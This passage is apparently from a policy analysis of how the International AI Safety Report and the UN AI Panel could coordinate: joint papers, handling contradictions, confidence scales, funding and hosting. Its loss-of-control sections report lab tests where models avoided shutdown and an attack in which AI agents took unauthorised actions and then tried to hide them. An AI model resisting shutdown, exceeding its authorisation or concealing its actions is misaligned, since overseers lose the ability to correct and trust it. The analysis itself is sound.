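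About 145 experts from 35 countries took part. The heads of the technology panel and of two IPCC working groups steered the project, which followed the IPCC's procedures. Experts and governments reviewed the drafts, and government delegates approved the summary line by line in Addis Ababa in April 2005, about two and a half years after the request.

The report estimated that equipment and products emitted about 2.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent of these gases in 2002, and that available measures could cut the emissions expected in 2015 by about half. Governments under the Montreal Protocol then asked the technology panel for a supplement on what this meant for the ozone layer. In 2016 they agreed in Kigali to phase down HFCs as well. Much else happened in the 11 years between the joint report and that agreement, so the report deserves only part of the credit, but it gave both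 groups of negotiators the same figures to work from.

### The biodiversity and climate workshop

The IPCC and IPBES chose a lighter procedure when they first worked together, co-sponsoring a workshop on biodiversity and climate change. The pandemic forced the organisers to postpone it from May 2020, and it took place online over four days that December. The two bodies set up a steering committee of 12 scientists, which selected 50 experts. Hans-Otto Pörtner, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on climate impacts, led the committee with Robert Scholes, a South African ecologist.

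The participants wrote the report, and outside experts peer-reviewed it. It did not go through the formal review of the IPCC or IPBES, and no government approved it. Both bodies said that sponsoring the workshop did not mean they endorsed its conclusions. The report came out on 10 June 2021, less than six months after the workshop.

Its main conclusion was that governments had mostly treated climate change and the loss of biodiversity as separate problems, and that some climate measures damage nature, such as growing large plantations of a single bioenergy crop or planting trees on natural grassland. The participants found that measures to protect nature, by contrast, usually help the climate too.

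The IPCC's 2022 report on climate impacts cited the workshop report, so the workshop's findings eventually went through the IPCC's full procedure. Pörtner also led that volume, which put him in a similar position to Bengio. But the IPCC's expert and government reviewers had a chance to object, and the UN Panel has no equivalent step.

### What a joint AI paper would need

The two precedents suggest choosing a subject on which one body's advice could cause problems for the other. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a good candidate. The Safety Report has a section on managing their risks, since users can remove the safeguards. The UN Panel is concerned that most countries depend on AI systems they cannot inspect or adapt to local needs, and open-weight models are one of the few ways to avoid this. The General Assembly also listed the development of open models among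 the Dialogue's topics. A minister who reads only one report could learn about only half of the problem, as a government could have with HFCs.

The 2005 procedure would be too slow. A paper on open-weight models that took two and a half years would discuss models that few people still used. Government delegates would also have to approve its summary, and neither AI body has a way to organise that. The workshop is a better precedent. If the AI bodies held a workshop in mid-December 2026 and worked at the same speed as the earlier one, the paper would be ready just before the Geneva summit in June 2027. That timetable would be ambitious, because nobody appears to have started planning.

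The resolution that created the UN Panel does not mention papers written with another organisation, so the legal status of a joint paper needs some care. If the participants published the text as their own, as happened in 2021, the UN Panel would not have to present it as one of its reports. The two bodies could record this arrangement in an exchange of letters or a memorandum of understanding.

A small steering committee with equal numbers from each side could then choose the participants. None of the five people who have worked for both bodies should lead it, especially not Bengio, or the paper would look like one man's view rather than an agreement between the two. About half the experts could come from outside both bodies. All the peer reviewers should come from outside, including some from countries that use open models but have no large AI developers of their own.

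A joint paper also gives readers one reading of the evidence instead of two separate ones. To limit this loss, each team can write a few pages on what it thinks the evidence shows before they meet, and the teams can publish both statements with the final paper. Readers could then see where the two groups agreed from the start and where one persuaded the other. If the teams still disagreed after four days of discussion, the paper should include both positions and the studies behind them. Each body could cite the paper in its next report, as long as it counted it as one source.

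## When the reports seem to contradict each other

No joint paper will explain most of the differences officials find between the two AI reports. A minister may read in the Safety Report that current AI systems cannot escape human control, and in the UN Panel's report that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems. Before deciding which report to believe, the minister's staff need to check whether the two statements conflict.

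### Four explanations to check

Two scientific bodies may appear to contradict each other because they answered different questions, used the same word for different things, required different evidence before accepting a claim, or relied on evidence from different dates. If none of these explains the difference, the scientists really disagree about what the research shows.

| Explanation | How to check | What would help |
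|---|---|---|
| Different questions | Write out the question that each body answered | Publishing both questions next to the answers |
| Different definitions | Put one body's definition into the other's sentence and see if it is still true | A shared glossary |
| Different standards of evidence | Compare the studies each body accepted and the weight it gave them | Published rules for choosing and weighing studies |
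| Real disagreement | See if the conclusions still differ when the question, terms and studies are the same | New research |

Several of these explanations can apply to one dispute, as the World Health Organization (WHO) discovered with a weedkiller.

### Glyphosate: a hazard and a risk

In March 2015, WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup and many other weedkillers, as "probably carcinogenic". In May 2016, the Joint Meeting on Pesticide Residues, an expert group that WHO runs with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people through their diet. Reuters reported that this appeared to contradict IARC's finding, but the campaign website GMWatch disputed that.

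WHO's *Food safety* (16 May 2016) explains that IARC identifies hazards, while the pesticide meeting assesses risks. A hazard is something that can cause harm, and a risk is how likely that harm is at a given level of exposure. In EcoWatch's *UN Says Glyphosate ‘Unlikely’ to Cause Cancer* (2016), the toxicologist David Eastmond gives the example of a shark, which is a hazard both in an aquarium and near a surfer but a serious risk only to the surfer.

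IARC asked whether glyphosate could cause cancer at some level of exposure, for instance among farm workers, while the pesticide meeting asked whether the traces in food would. WHO called the two kinds of work "different, yet complementary", because identifying a hazard is the first step in assessing a risk. The meeting had taken up glyphosate because of IARC's classification.

The different questions explain only part of the gap, because the two bodies also differed in their standards of evidence. IARC reviewed published studies, while the pesticide meeting also used unpublished ones. When the meeting's experts considered whether glyphosate damages genes, they gave most weight to studies of living mammals that had swallowed the chemical, and less to studies of distant species such as caimans. A scientist could reasonably object to either choice.

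There was also real disagreement, though mainly outside WHO. In November 2015, the European Food Safety Authority considered the same question as IARC and reached a different answer, concluding that glyphosate was unlikely to be a carcinogenic hazard. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment noted that IARC has its own classification system, while the EU's follows an international standard. This explains some of the difference, but scientists also disagreed about how to interpret the animal studies. An official who had heard only about the distinction between hazard and risk would have thought the science was more settled than it was.

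WHO's explanation also came late. IARC's finding had been public for 14 months by the time the pesticide meeting reported, and each side could then quote a UN body. Agri-Pulse's *Glyphosate unlikely to pose cancer risk through diet WHO says* (2016) describes how IARC's finding had become a rallying cry for glyphosate's opponents, while the manufacturer, Monsanto, promoted the newer result.

Translation added to the confusion. In *Fragenliste zur Anhörung im Deutschen Bundestag am 28. September 2015*, Tritscher (2015) answered the German parliament's questions on WHO's behalf. The German text uses *Risiken* (risks) for the work of both bodies, then needs the English words "hazard" and "risk" to explain how that work differs. The UN works in six official languages, so the two AI bodies could easily run into the same problem.

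### Aspartame: two findings on the same day

For the sweetener aspartame, by contrast, IARC, which is WHO's cancer agency, and the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives, which WHO runs with the FAO, released their findings together on 14 July 2023. WHO's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) explains that IARC classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic because of limited evidence linking it to liver cancer. The committee kept its existing daily limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

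According to the release, that limit is 2,800 milligrams of aspartame a day for an adult weighing 70 kg. With 200 to 300 milligrams in a can of diet drink, that person would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed it, assuming no aspartame from other food. The release also explains that IARC's categories rank the strength of the evidence, not how likely a person is to develop cancer.

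Because both results came out at once, neither side could spend a year campaigning on only one. Authorities and journalists could report the two together, and some did so the same day. FSAI's *Aspartame* (2023), a notice from Ireland's food safety authority, gave both results, and FoodNavigator's *WHO classes aspartame ‘possibly carcinogenic’ but safe to consume* (2023) had both in its headline. IARC's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023) offered the press release in six languages and a joint summary of the findings. An opinion piece, Eurasia Review's *Aspartame Hazard And Risk Assessment Results Released*, called it a model press release.

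Some confusion remained. Reuters had reported IARC's expected classification about two weeks earlier, so many people first heard only the more alarming half. On the day itself, New Food's headline, *Aspartame “possibly carcinogenic to humans”, confirms WHO* (2023), still left out the committee's conclusion. Even the FSAI began its notice by writing that both bodies had assessed "the risks" of aspartame, though it then explained the difference correctly. A sweetener trade association told Ingredients Network that IARC's review was "potentially confusing for consumers", and pointed out that pickled vegetables are in the same category.

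A few headlines cannot show how well the public understood the result. Aspartame was an easier case than glyphosate because the two bodies largely agreed about the evidence. IARC called it limited, and the committee found the link with cancer in humans unconvincing. The joint release is therefore a good model for explaining how two bodies' questions differ, but the bodies had no real disagreement to explain.

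### What the AI reports mean by their terms

The two reports use many of the same terms. The UN panel's report has no glossary but defines some terms in the text. The International AI Safety Report has a glossary and also defines important terms in its opening chapters.

| Term | Safety Report | UN Panel's Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Described in the introduction as "systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight" | A computer system that "can plan and autonomously act towards achieving goals" with the tools it has |
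| General-purpose AI | Models and systems "capable of performing a wide variety of tasks across different contexts" | AI with the "ability to perform, or adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" | No definition |
| Systemic risk | A risk that results from the widespread use of highly capable AI across society and the economy | No definition; the term covers groups of interacting agents and chatbots that flatter their users |

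The UN Panel and the Safety Report's introduction give overlapping descriptions of an AI agent, but only the Panel's requires planning. A customer service program that issues refunds by following fixed steps, with nobody checking, could be an agent in the Safety Report's sense because it acts in the world with little oversight. It makes no plans, so it would not fit the Panel's description. If the two bodies counted incidents involving agents, they could get different totals from the same list.

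The two reports define general-purpose AI in almost the same way, but the definitions are hard to apply. The protein model AlphaFold is usually considered task-specific, but the International AI Safety Report classifies its third version as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to other tasks in biology. The UN Panel's report does not classify AlphaFold, but it attributes recent gains in science to "purpose-built, task-specific AI".

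This could affect policy. The UN Panel also considers task-specific systems easier to govern in high-stakes fields, so a health ministry might conclude that AI models for biology need little extra attention. But some of those models fall within the scope of the Safety Report's risk assessment.

The Safety Report notes in a footnote that the EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. The Safety Report and the UN panel's reports could likewise note where their definitions differ from each other's, without the two bodies having to agree on a single definition.

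### Loss of control in the two reports

The International AI Safety Report concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss-of-control scenario. A system would have to evade oversight, work alone for long periods and resist attempts to shut it down, and combine these abilities in the real world. Researchers have seen rudimentary forms of some of them in laboratories, but the systems usually failed in basic ways or the researchers noticed what they were doing.

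The United Nations panel writes that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as systems gain more agency, and that current oversight cannot manage it adequately. In the executive summary of its report, the panel writes that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", but in the governance chapter it writes more mildly that they "remain underdeveloped".

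The Safety Report's conclusion is mostly about what current systems can do, while the UN Panel's is mostly about whether people have good enough means of controlling them. Both can be true, just as a building without a working fire alarm may not be on fire.

The two reports may also mean different things by "loss of control". Suppose an agent deletes a company's files against instructions and the staff then switch it off. The company briefly lost control of the agent, but this would not count as loss of control under the Safety Report's definition, because the staff had a clear way to regain it. The UN Panel gives no definition, so readers cannot tell whether its warning covers such cases.

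The reports also present their evidence differently. The UN Panel cites no source in its main paragraph on loss of control, and it supports its statement that control methods remain underdeveloped with only a 2015 paper on designing AI systems that would accept correction. Its executive summary does not describe the conditions of the laboratory tests in which systems avoided being shut down. Bengio and colleagues explain that in one such experiment, researchers told the models to achieve a goal "at all costs". This instruction makes the result less surprising, but the result is still relevant because users may give careless instructions.

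The contrast became sharper in September 2026, when the UN Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack and Bengio said that all three conditions for losing control (goal, capability and environment) had come together. Seven months earlier, the Safety Report, which he chairs, had stated that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. The attack is newer than the Safety Report's evidence, which stops before December 2025. But it also ended after three days, so it probably would not meet the report's definition of loss of control.

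The brief's three conditions closely match the Safety Report's analysis, which covers a system's capabilities, its propensity to use them against people's intentions, and where people deploy it. The two bodies can therefore use the same framework to compare their judgements, though they have not published a comparison.

### A possible real disagreement

The chapters on the economy may contain a real disagreement. The International AI Safety Report says economists' forecasts differ partly because economists disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. The United Nations panel cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters, and concludes that the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, "not whether AI advances".

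A finance ministry would want to know which is right. If the first is, it should closely follow tests of AI capabilities, and if the second is, it should put more effort into studying how firms and workers adapt. But the survey figures the UN Panel cites are for US productivity growth by 2030, while the Safety Report's explanation has no end date, so no one can say the two disagree until both cover the same period.

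### Broad consensus and a chair's decision

How each body agrees on its text also affects how firmly it states a finding. The members of the United Nations panel affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with their report, presumably meaning that the agreement was not unanimous. They do not define "broad", so a reader cannot know whether 25 or 39 of the 40 members supported a particular sentence.

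People who disagree can often reach consensus by choosing words they can all accept. The phrase "grows significantly" gives no starting level, so a member who thinks the risk is tiny and one who thinks it is already large can both accept it. The Panel does not publish its discussions, so outsiders cannot tell whether its members chose the phrase for this reason.

On the Safety Report, Bengio can keep a clear sentence even if an adviser objects to it, but critics can then dismiss it as his personal view. The first report's rules reduced this problem by letting government nominees record a differing view, as Ireland's nominee did. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 introduction that contributors "differ on some points" but do not list those points there.

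The UN Panel has a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus. It documents disagreements among outside researchers, noting for example that economic forecasts "span an order of magnitude", but it records no dissent by its own members. It could publish how many members support each main finding, without naming them. When the two reports differ, governments could then tell whether the two bodies disagree or the Panel's own members are split on the same question.

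### Calibrated confidence language

When a scientist writes that something is "likely", one reader may take it to mean a 55% chance and another a 95% chance. Calibrated language gives such words fixed meanings. The IPCC uses two scales for this.

Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high. Authors judge how strong the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how far the studies and experts agree (low, medium or high). Robust evidence with high agreement gives high or very high confidence. Confidence is expressed in words, without a percentage.

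The likelihood scale is for findings to which authors can assign a probability.

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

In its 2021 report, for instance, the IPCC called human influence "very likely" the main driver of the worldwide retreat of glaciers since the 1990s, meaning a probability of 90% or more. The two scales also separate ideas that people often confuse. Calling an event unlikely means that scientists have reason to think it will not happen, whereas low confidence means that they do not know much about it.

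Both reports use "likely" without a number. The UN Panel has no scale that defines such terms, and the Safety Report does not appear to have one either. The UN Panel does list subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including the effects of AI on jobs. The Safety Report explains that evidence for some risks is robust, while for others it comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This is useful, but it describes groups of risks rather than each finding. The Safety Report also includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress but describe what could happen rather than how probable it is.

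A shared scale of likelihood terms would make contradictions easier to detect. If one report called an outcome "likely" and the other called it "very likely", both could be right because the ranges would overlap. The ranges for "likely" and "unlikely" would not overlap, so the teams would know they had a contradiction to explain.

Readers can still misunderstand terms that have fixed definitions. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, readers took the IPCC's probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and interpreted them more accurately when the numbers appeared next to the words. IARC's "probably" and "possibly" also have fixed meanings. They rank the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, but many people think they describe the chance of getting it.

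For many questions about AI, scientists have too little data to support a probability. The two bodies could start with the confidence scale, apply it only to their main findings, and give a percentage where a forecast supports it.

### A procedure for handling differences

The two bodies could deal with most apparent contradictions by sharing a glossary, telling each other about conflicting findings in advance, and publishing a note that explains the difference.

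The glossary could begin with about 20 terms that both reports use often, including the four in the table of definitions. Where the two bodies can't agree on a definition, the glossary should give both definitions, with an example that fits only one. It should be written in all six official UN languages from the start, because translators can notice ambiguities that English speakers miss.

Advance notice is fairly simple because the reports come out at different times. The team that publishes later can compare its finished text with the other team's published report. If it finds a conflict, it can notify the other team about two weeks before publication. The other team could correct a factual error or explain its own finding, but could not ask for a different conclusion. Only a few people should know about the conflict before publication, since the early news report about aspartame showed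 how easily incomplete information can leak.

The note should quote both findings, state which of the four explanations applies, and list the main studies on each side. It should also state what governments can rely on in the meantime. Each body would sign only its own part. If the two bodies can't agree on why they differ, the note should include each body's explanation.

The note would need only a few sentences on loss of control. It could say that the Safety Report assessed whether AI systems could escape control with no clear way to regain it, and concluded from evidence before December 2025 that they could not yet do so. The UN Panel assessed whether reliable means of control exist and found that they do not. The note would add that the two teams had not yet compared their views of the Hugging Face attack. A minister could then support work on better controls without believing that AI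 systems had already escaped.

| Step | When | Draft conclusions exchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared glossary | Before writing | No |
| Published questions and rules of evidence | Before writing | No |
| Comparison with the other body's published report | When the draft is complete | No |
| Advance notice | After the text is final | No drafts, only the final wording of conflicting findings |
| Public note | On the day of publication | No |

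Someone who has worked for only one of the two bodies should manage this on each side, which rules out Bengio.

A public note might draw attention to differences that few people would have noticed, but campaigners and the manufacturer found the differences over glyphosate on their own. An AI company opposing a new rule could already quote the Safety Report on the limits of current systems, and a campaigner could quote the UN Panel on the lack of reliable controls. To save time, the bodies could limit the notes to about five findings a year that might change a government's decision.

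### Pressure to agree

A more serious objection is that contact between the teams will push them towards the same answer. A team could easily soften a sentence to avoid explaining in public why respected colleagues reached a different conclusion. Governments would then see two reports in agreement without knowing that one team had given way.

Some experimental evidence supports this concern. In a 2011 study by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, 144 students in Zurich estimated facts such as Switzerland's population density. When the students could see each other's answers, their estimates moved closer together without becoming much more accurate, and the students grew more confident. Scientists who spend months on an assessment are in a different position from students making quick guesses, but they also care what their colleagues think.

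The main safeguard is for a team to settle its conclusion before it contacts the other body, so that the contact cannot influence the conclusion. If the team changes the text afterwards, it should publish the earlier wording and the reason for the change. It can justify a change by citing a new study it had missed, but not by a wish to avoid a contradiction.

The pesticide meeting shows that experts can take another body's work seriously and still disagree with it. WHO says the meeting's members considered IARC's data on glyphosate and its interpretation of them before reaching their own conclusion. They had IARC's published review and did not have to negotiate over a draft.

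The AI bodies can work the same way. They can agree on a glossary, publish their questions and rules of evidence, and adopt a common confidence scale without seeing each other's conclusions. Either body can also compare the published reports and issue its own explanation, as the BfR did for glyphosate. If the two teams think even two weeks' notice is too risky, they can publish the joint note a few weeks after both reports are public. Journalists could then report a contradiction before the explanation appeared, but nobody could suspect that one team had changed its findings to suit the other.

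## Hosts, money and what happens if one report stops

Shared source lists, joint papers and notes on contradictions all require both bodies to still exist in a few years, and neither is guaranteed to. The Safety Report depends mainly on one government's institute, while the UN Panel depends on a few donors and on a mandate that the General Assembly can change.

### Who staffs and pays for the two reports

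The UK government's second Key Update, from November 2025, lists 13 members of the Safety Report's secretariat. Eight work at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila in Quebec. The UK commissioned both the first edition and the 2026 edition, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report.

The United Nations names 21 people in the UN Panel's secretariat. Nine are the rapporteurs from other UN bodies, who probably have other work too, and two handle fundraising and logistics. The secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body set up by eBay's founder. It writes that the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without their money and help in kind.

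| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Named staff | 13 | 21, including nine rapporteurs |
| Where they work | UK AI Security Institute; Mila | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies; other UN bodies |
| Known supporters | UK government | Germany, Japan, Spain, Omidyar Network Fund |
| Next point of uncertainty | Commissioning of a third edition | Possible review of its terms in 2027; members' terms end in February 2029 |

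The UN's list of donors gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether one of the four pays for most of the work. This matters for the Panel's independence, since Ahmed has already reported links between donors and AI developers. It also matters for the Panel's survival, because the UN's regular budget has been shrinking and is unlikely to make up for the loss of a large donor.

Having several funders is not automatically safer than having one. Suppose each funder has a probability *q* of leaving in a given year, and each decides independently. The chance that at least one of *m* funders leaves is

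1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

If *q* is 10%, a report with a single funder has a 10% chance of losing all its money. With four equal funders, the chance that all of them leave is 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one leaves is 34%. A report that needs its whole budget would be more likely to stop with four funders than with one. If it can continue after losing a quarter of its budget, it stops only when two or more funders leave, and the risk falls to about 5%.

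Funders' decisions are linked. Germany, Japan and Spain also nominate advisers to the Safety Report, so a change in how these governments view AI assessments could weaken both bodies at once.

### Four criteria for a host

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues looked for a permanent host for the narrower report and set out four criteria. The host should be competent, with the necessary money, expertise, experience and connections. It should be independent, so that it can learn from many governments and companies without any of them taking control. It should be robust enough to keep working when its members or funders are in a political or commercial dispute. It should also be globally inclusive, attracting a wide range of countries, including at least those that do most to develop and use advanced AI.

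They rated three candidates, and described the ratings as relative and as a first step towards closer analysis.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

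The network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, barely existed when Pouget and colleagues wrote. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute reported on one of the network's meetings in February 2026, in a piece whose title mentions both consensus and open questions on how to evaluate AI. The network has therefore shown some competence in testing, but testing is only part of what the Safety Report covers.

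The network's "strong" rating for robustness now looks too generous. Pouget and colleagues thought that a small group with a technical focus would avoid dramatic disagreements. But in February 2025 the UK replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and that June the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network survived both changes, but they show how quickly a government can redirect the staff an international report would rely on. The rating for inclusiveness is still fair. The network started with nine countries and the EU, but not China, while 29 countries nominate advisers to the Safety Report.

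The OECD earned its "strong" rating for competence partly through yearly technical reports such as the *Economic Outlook*. At the time, it was piloting a system for AI companies to report how they manage risks under a G7 code of conduct. The system launched in February 2025, and about 20 organisations submitted reports in the first round. This gives the OECD regular contact with the developers, although the companies write their own answers.

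The OECD's weakness is that its 38 members generally decide by consensus, so an American objection could stop it from taking on the Safety Report. Pouget and colleagues cited the negotiations on a global tax treaty as an example of the OECD's difficulty in working beyond its membership. In January 2025, the US president declared that the tax deal had no force in the United States, which shows that a change of government in one large member can also disrupt the OECD's work. The organisation runs some programmes that only interested countries pay for and that non-members can join, such as the PISA tests of school pupils, so the United States might agree to stay out instead of blocking the project. China could take part in the same way, but not as an equal member of the organisation.

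The International Science Council is a non-governmental body whose members are mostly national academies and international scientific unions. Its competence for this work remains uncertain, since its work on AI has included a review of how countries are preparing their research systems for the technology, which is very different from assessing the most capable models. It also tends to receive money project by project. But American and Chinese scientific organisations both belong to it and can take part when their governments do not, an advantage that has become more valuable since 2024.

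The Council could pay for the work by using the funding model of one of its committees, the Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research. That committee has 46 member states, which fund it and send delegates to set its main directions, while scientists do the research. Countries with smaller research programmes can join as associates without a vote. A similar membership for the Safety Report would spread the cost and let poorer countries take part. However, Pouget and colleagues warn that such a structure can weaken political commitment. They note that governments have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002, despite solid findings on climate change in Antarctica.

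By the same criteria, the present UK arrangement is strong on competence, since the secretariat has supported two full editions, but weaker on robustness, because a single government can end it. A sensible compromise would be for the Science Council to become the formal host, with funding from several countries and technical staff lent by the UK institute and Mila. The secretariat already works across two countries, so the change would be smaller than it sounds. None of the three candidates appears to have offered to take over.

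### The third edition and the summits

No government appears to have announced that it has commissioned a third edition of the Safety Report or chosen its chair. Work may still have begun, because much of the preparation takes place out of public view. The second edition's planning phase ran from February to July 2025, according to a copy on a Chinese website, *2026年国际人工智能安全报告* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), so planning started a year before publication. On the same schedule, writing would already be under way for an edition due in February 2027, and planning for one due in June 2027 would have started around June 2026.

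The UK remains the most likely sponsor, since it has agreed to provide the secretariat until countries choose a long-term host. Bengio and colleagues describe the series as mandated by the nations at Bletchley, so a new edition would not need a new international agreement. But the mandate does not oblige any particular country to pay.

Bengio has pledged to keep supporting such reports, but he did not say he would chair the next one. His UN term lasts until February 2029, and leading both bodies takes a lot of time. A new chair for the next report would end his double role, and Stephen Clare or Carina Prunkl, the lead writers of the 2026 edition, could provide continuity.

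The summits have given the Safety Report a deadline and an audience of ministers, but each host sets its own agenda. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from BAKOM, Switzerland's communications office, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and does not mention the Safety Report. But in an earlier speech offering to host a future summit, a Swiss speaker named the report as an example of a shared evidence base, according to Digital Watch's *Welcome address*. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Both countries nominate advisers to the Safety Report, so they at least know it well.

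The Geneva summit in June 2027 may be the best opportunity so far to find the Safety Report a permanent home. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rosti spoke of establishing stable and effective processes for international dialogue. The summit will take place back to back with AI for Good, a large conference run by the UN's telecommunications agency, so officials from many countries outside the Safety Report's group should be in Geneva that week.

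The government has also appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. CERN's member states contribute in proportion to their national income, and Gianotti has spent years dealing with the politics of that arrangement. If the Swiss organisers put hosting on the agenda, governments could at least agree on who will pay for the next two or three editions.

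### The United States and other governments

The US government has openly opposed the way the UN set up its panel. The US was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's 40 members in February 2026. Of the UN's 193 member states, 72 did not vote, but this is weak evidence of their views because absences are common. The vote was only on who should sit on the panel, not on whether it should exist.

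The American position on the Safety Report is less clear. The 2026 edition had no American nominee, but that does not show whether the government withdrew, let the seat lapse or objected to the text. American scientists, including Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, were still among the advisers to the second Key Update.

| Government | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nominee in July 2025, none named in 2026 | Voted against the appointments; two American members |
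| China | Has a nominee | Two Chinese members; wants capacity-building to be a core issue |
| United Kingdom | Commissions the report and houses most of the secretariat | One British member; asked for published procedures; not a listed donor |
| Germany, Japan and Spain | Each has a nominee | Donors; four members between them |
| Russia | No nominee | One Russian member |

China takes part in both processes and has a reason to support each. The Safety Report gives it a seat among countries with advanced AI industries, and the UN Panel covers the development questions that China raises on behalf of poorer countries. But China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, which could one day commission its own assessments as an alternative.

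An assessment body can survive without American support. In 2017, the US government moved to end its funding of the IPCC, and France's president promised that Europe would make up the difference. In February 2025, NASA ended its contract for staff who supported one of the IPCC's three working groups. In January 2026, the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC and IPBES, but both have continued.

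AI is a harder case because American companies hold so much of the evidence. Climate scientists can measure temperatures anywhere, but nobody outside the companies can fully examine most of the leading models. An assessment of AI therefore depends more on American companies' cooperation than on the American government's vote. The Safety Report has kept that cooperation so far. Several of the companies reviewed drafts of an edition for which the American government nominated no one.

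### If the Safety Report ends

An assessment that lapses can take many years to replace. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, produced by more than 1,300 experts, ended in 2005 without a successor. Governments set up IPBES, which also assesses biodiversity, only in 2012, and its first global assessment came out in 2019, 14 years after the earlier one. With AI, a gap of even two years would leave governments with descriptions of models that few people still used.

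The UN Panel already exists, so the gap would be narrower. Its September brief on the Hugging Face attack shows it can handle technical evidence on advanced AI. According to ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026), the Panel compared the agents' written reasoning with the record of what they did, and concluded that the agents had identified their actions as unauthorised and then tried to hide them. The Panel could give such work to a standing working group on advanced AI, which the resolution allows, and publish a brief on the subject each year between its annual reports.

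However, the Panel did not have to collect its own evidence on that attack, because others had already investigated it. The Safety Report's team follows the research on many subjects where no such investigation exists, such as safeguards and the reliability of tests. The Panel's three drafting assistants could not take over the work of more than 30 writers.

Governments would also lose their regular chance to comment on drafts, since the UN Panel has no equivalent. The UN Panel could not take over military subjects unless the General Assembly changed its mandate, which it is unlikely to do for the most sensitive topics. On those topics, governments would have to rely on their own institutes or on what their allies share.

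National publications could supply some of the missing technical evidence. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes a public summary of two years of government testing, covering cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and AI's influence on people. The UN Panel could use these results, but they come from one government and have not gone through international review.

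Pouget and colleagues suggest another way to get company data, through trusted intermediaries. A company would give confidential test results or usage figures to a separate organisation, which would combine them with other companies' data and remove identifying details before publication. Companies would need to know in advance how the intermediary would use their data. This system would make either report less dependent on its secretariat's personal contacts, so it is worth building even if both reports continue.

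An orderly ending would also need about a year's notice. The Safety Report's team could use the time to hand over its source lists and glossary, introduce the UN Panel to its reviewers and mark the questions it considers most urgent. The UK owns the copyright in the Key Update, but the UK's usual open licence would allow a successor to reuse such material. Moving two or three of the technical staff to the UN secretariat would preserve more knowledge than an archive would.

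### If the UN Panel loses support

The UN Panel is more likely to decline gradually than to be abolished by a formal vote. Donors could give less, governments could narrow the mandate in 2027, or few good candidates might apply when the current members' terms end in 2029.

A shortage of money would not stop the Panel at once, because its members are unpaid and hold most of their meetings online. The first cuts would probably fall on travel, staff and translation. These cuts would affect the Panel's main strength, because members from poorer countries are less likely to have an employer who can pay for their travel, and many officials need the report in a language other than English.

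If the Panel closed, governments would lose the only AI assessment that every member state helped create. Countries outside the Safety Report's group would have no comparable body to ask for evidence on AI in their schools, clinics or farms. The Global Dialogue could continue, but diplomats would arrive without a shared account of the research, and each delegation could bring the studies that suited it.

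The Safety Report could replace part of this. Its team could fairly easily bring back the subjects it dropped after the 2025 edition, such as bias and privacy. It could also widen its Expert Advisory Panel by letting each of the UN's five regional groups choose three or four experts from countries without a seat. Adding a nominee from every UN member state would make the panel too large to review a draft.

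The International AI Safety Report should not try to cover everything in the UN Panel's mandate. Adding health, agriculture and education would slow the work and draw the team away from advanced AI. Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports because of this trade-off. UN agencies are better placed to assess AI in their own fields, and UNESCO, the UN human rights office and the UN Industrial Development Organization have already lent rapporteurs to the Panel. But the agencies would produce separate reports, and nobody would be responsible for comparing them.

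If governments narrowed the Panel's mandate to development and access to AI, the overlap with the Safety Report would almost disappear, along with most of the risk of contradictions. But countries with no part in the Safety Report would lose their only source of UN evidence on advanced AI.

### If both continue and others multiply

The third case is already happening. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) covers the third report of AI100, a Stanford project that assesses AI every five years. The 127-page report, led by Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, came out on 10 November 2026. Officials can also read a growing number of other publications.

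| Assessment | How often | What it adds | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
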